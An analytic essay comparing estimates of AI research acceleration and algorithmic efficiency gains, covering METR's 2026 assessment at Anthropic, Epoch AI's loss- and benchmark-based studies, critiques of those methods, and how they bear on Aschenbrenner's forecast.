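METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and studying internal data to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. Its main public measurement uses the AECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the rate to be about 2x on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

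Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR said this drop may have occurred because the earlier Anthropic figures are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

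METR guessed that AI's contribution to research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers cannot fully assess this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

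METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But companies also use compute to test research ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this accounts for much of the change. Tadepalli uses a simple model of research:

software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

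If AI doubles what researchers can do, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has good reason to double its research compute as well. The extra labour multiplies progress by 2⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.46, and the extra compute by 2⁰·⁴⁵, or 1.37, for a total of 2x. On this basis, 55% of the credit goes to AI. Splitting METR's 80% the same way gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

The split assumes that Anthropic could expand its research compute in step and at a steady price. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company should buy fewer, and AI's share is larger. With the same exponents, AI's share reaches 80% of the joint effect only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5x with every doubling. The share also depends on how it is defined. Anthropic may have bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, in which case METR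 could reasonably attribute the whole effect to AI. Records of how the company divided its compute would show how much its research compute grew, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among the figures it proposes to share.

### Why faster scores are not a higher efficiency factor

METR's 1.9 compares two speeds on a scale of ability, while Amodei's 4x is a fall in cost. Multiplying them to get 7.6x a year would be a mistake. If each OOM of effective compute adds the same number of points, then:

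points per year = points per OOM × (OOMs of compute per year + OOMs of efficiency per year)

If efficiency was improving 4x a year (0.60 OOMs) and training compute was growing 5x (0.70 OOMs), the total was 1.30 OOMs a year. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, the total must reach 2.47 OOMs. If compute keeps growing 5x a year, efficiency has to supply 1.77 of those OOMs, or about 59x a year. If training compute was flat throughout, efficiency only has to go from 0.60 to 1.14 OOMs, or 14x a year. With METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 in place of 1.9, the results are 13x and 7x. The same kind of measurement is therefore compatible with very different efficiency factors.

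Even these calculations assume that an OOM always adds the same number of points. Reinforcement learning can break that assumption by raising scores on tasks with checkable answers more than it raises general ability. It may already have done so before the period METR studied. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline therefore falls mostly within a period when progress was already fast.

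OpenAI's pretraining loss, by contrast, has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in ability scores, according to a METR estimate reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Researchers have not agreed on the reason.

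## Epoch AI's estimates and how the public figures compare

AI companies keep most of their measurements secret, so outsiders have to infer the yearly gain from published models. The best-known outside estimates come from Epoch AI, whose central estimate rose from about 3x a year in a 2024 study to about 6x in a 2025 study. Anson Ho, first author on both studies, gave his own best guess of 10x in a February 2026 essay.

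### Estimating 3x from loss

*Algorithmic progress in language models* covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each one, Ho and his colleagues recorded the loss on a standard collection of text, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the publication date. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

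effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods raise effective compute at the combined rate a + b. The compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with an interval from 1.8x to 6.3x, which Epoch AI rounds to 3x.

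The true uncertainty is larger, because the result depends on the form of the equation. Ho and his colleagues tried about 90 versions. Pooling the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to gains of 256x down to 1.6x a year. Epoch AI later recalculated the main interval with updated data and got 1.5x to 64x a year. Compute and methods improved together over the period, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them lowered the loss.

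At 3x a year, the gain from 2014 to 2023 comes to about 22,000x. No comparison between models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000x. The study also found that more compute explained 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, and algorithms 5% to 40%. Aschenbrenner assumes a larger share for algorithms, with the two contributing about equally.

### Estimating 6x from benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced loss with a general score of ability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and his colleagues then assumed a simple relationship:

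ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the ability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Estimating k requires families of models that differ in size but share the same methods. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time, excluding those known to be distilled. Matching a year's rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) times as much compute, or about 6x.

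Because k is in the exponent, small differences in k change the estimate greatly. The first two families give 5x and 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Together, the three intervals span 1x to 50x (the later essay gives 2x to 50x). The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The rise from 3x to 6x does not show that progress doubled in speed. The two studies cover different years, their intervals overlap almost completely, and benchmarks capture some post-training gains that loss does not.

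### The personal guess of 10x

Ho's 10x estimate covers all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He gave no calculation for it in the Epoch AI essay, but he thought existing estimates didn't fully capture post-training, and too few companies publish their post-training compute for anyone to measure the trend. The only yearly figure he found for post-training was 3x, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning.

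Ho also tested the guess against particular models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho found this hard to believe of two models with fairly similar designs, unless better data or larger scale explained much of the difference.

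### Higher figures for catching up

Aaron Scher's catch-up analysis for MIRI used a separate trend line for each level of ability. The median line falls 16x a year, while an average using his own weights gives about 60x. Some lines rest on only a few models, and one falls 30,000x a year. The Epoch AI essay describes how such numbers arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would give a yearly gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

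One critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, and the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew the claim, though he still thought the fall in the average was significant for two models. He also suspected that newer models were better tuned to the tests, and noted that reasoning models use more compute when they answer. The two disagreed less about the overall rate than this exchange suggests. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20x fall in the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model, and the critic's forecast implied about 13x.

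Scher's overall guess for catch-up progress was 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. This does not justify raising estimates of progress at the frontier to the same level, because developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of better models.

### The figures side by side

The table compares the main yearly figures. The four-year totals assume that the rate stays constant.

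| Source | Yearly gain | OOMs a year | Halving time | Over four years | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.68x | 0.23 | 16 months | 8x | Operations needed to match one image classifier | Measured |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 81x | Compute for a fixed pretraining loss | Measured |
| Aschenbrenner | 3.2x | 0.50 | 7.2 months | 100x | Algorithmic efficiency without unhobbling | Judged from measurements |
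| Amodei | 4x | 0.60 | 6 months | 256x | Cost of training, apparently including engineering and hardware | Guessed |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 1,300x | Compute for a fixed benchmark score, with some post-training | Measured |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 10,000x | All training compute, including post-training | Guessed |

Three of the figures lie between 3x and 4x, but they are not independent. Aschenbrenner took his rate partly from Epoch AI's work. Amodei started from his team's 1.68x and guessed a higher figure, then linked to "another estimate" without naming it. If that was Epoch AI's 2024 paper, he knew its result when he published his figure. Ho's essay uses Amodei's number as support for rapid progress. So the agreement comes mainly from one uncertain measurement and one insider's guess. The guess adds some independent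 evidence because Amodei could see Anthropic's internal results.

The figures also measure different things. If Amodei's 4x includes cheaper hardware, removing that gain leaves about 2.8x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) similarly argues that the apparent agreement between Epoch AI's estimate, Amodei's and the 3x that Gundlach and colleagues found for inference hides "three totally different stories". It suggests that Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and sees the share drop to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore the 60%, they could call this a 1.5x compute multiplier. But the company is using its chips no better than it did before the purchase, so anyone who multiplies the 1.5x by the growth in chips will overstate the total.

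The same essay also compares training costs. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's small open project nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell about 600x, or 2.5x a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. The essay suggests that hardware contributed 6x, core algorithms 5x, engineering 2.5x and better data 8x. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but if the 6x for hardware is right, the remaining 100x works out to only 1.9x a year. Amodei's 4x a year would have given 16,000x over the same period. The comparison doesn't rule out 4x as the current rate, since he was guessing about 2025. It also concerns a very small model, and some methods help large models more.

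### Differences between developers

The equation behind the 3x estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some have better methods than others, and that they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If companies with worse methods make up for them with larger training runs, larger runs seem to help less than they really do. The equation then attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time, which it treats as algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the equation underestimates algorithmic progress.

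Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year. A moderate correlation between good methods and large datasets lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and an equally strong negative correlation raised it to 93%.

A rough comparison suggests that the real error could be much larger. Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on loss, but the fit to historical models gives about 0.04. The calculation of algorithmic progress divides by this exponent, so the growth rate could be about nine times too high. If the growth rate behind the whole 3x is divided by nine, the gain falls to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13x a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and his colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data, but Ho later called the criticism "potentially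 quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Better data

Ho thinks most of the measured gain may come from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. When a large model writes training text for a smaller one, analysts usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, which overstates the efficiency of the whole process.

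Few studies quantify the gains from better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large comparison whose creators claimed a 10x gain for their best dataset, although most common web datasets were within 3x of one another. Better data also explains the 6x estimate more easily than the 3x estimate, because filtered and machine-written text can raise benchmark scores a lot while doing little to lower loss on an old collection of Wikipedia articles.

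### Gains that depend on scale

Part of the measured progress may come from the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, which was 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extends the curves for both architectures to 10²³ FLOP, roughly the scale of notable models in 2024 and 2025 on the trend it uses. Adding other improvements brings the total gain to more than 20,000x. A more careful version of the calculation gives a gain of 2.23x a year.

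In the paper's calculation, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 91% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Developers made each of those changes only once, but the training compute of leading models grew 4.2x a year, and an LSTM would have fallen further behind as models grew. By this reasoning, the measured gain over an LSTM would grow 63% a year even if nobody invented anything new. Measured against an ordinary transformer instead, the same models have a constant 2x gain, which comes from a design called mixture of experts.

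The main weakness is the extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, at least a million times less. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so the gap might be smaller with better settings.

The paper's comparison with Epoch AI is also too favourable. It compares a gain of 6,930x with Epoch AI's 22,000x, which leaves only about 3x unexplained, but the first figure covers eleven years and the second covers nine. At Epoch AI's rate of 2.83x a year, eleven years would give about 93,000x. That leaves about 13x unexplained, so better data and improvements that the experiments did not include could account for more of the gain.

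Scale dependence also does not explain recent progress well. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily.

Davidson argues that the problem matters less for companies' own figures, because they probably compare models only a short time apart. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3x. To remove the effect of scale, it could run the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. The bias is small because compute only tripled between the two models, whereas it grew about a millionfold over the period covered by Epoch AI's 2024 study. However,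 Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress.

A shortage of compute can also limit the search for new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago review which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, a company whose compute stopped growing would find fewer such advances. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, however, treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against projecting past progress forward.

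### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner expected algorithmic efficiency to add 1 to 3 OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a best guess of 2. In the 3.75 years from GPT-4's release to December 2026, a gain of 3x a year comes to 1.8 OOMs, close to his best guess with a year left in his forecast period. A gain of 6x a year comes to 2.9 OOMs and would pass the top of his range early in 2027. A gain of 10x a year comes to 3.75 OOMs, well above his range.

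The lowest of these rates best matches what Aschenbrenner was forecasting, but it comes from models published by 2023, so applying it to later years assumes that the rate stayed the same. The 6x rate covers part of the forecast period, but both it and the 10x rate include some post-training gains, which Aschenbrenner would have counted separately as unhobbling. The estimates are also too uncertain to settle the comparison. Ho's interval of 2x to 50x a year gives a total anywhere from 1.1 to 6.4 OOMs, and if Whitfill's ninefold correction were right, the total would be only 0.2.

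Physical compute seems to have grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected, at least at Anthropic. His trend of 0.5 OOMs a year implies growth of about 1.9 OOMs since GPT-4. Anthropic gave 10²⁶ FLOP as a ceiling for most of its 2026 models, which is only 0.4 to 1.1 OOMs above GPT-4 if GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model at that ceiling to match his combined trend of one OOM a year, algorithms would need to have added the other 2.7 to 3.4 OOMs, or roughly 5x to 8x a year. That is close to Epoch AI's 6x, but nobody has shown that these models are as capable as his trend implies, and the largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
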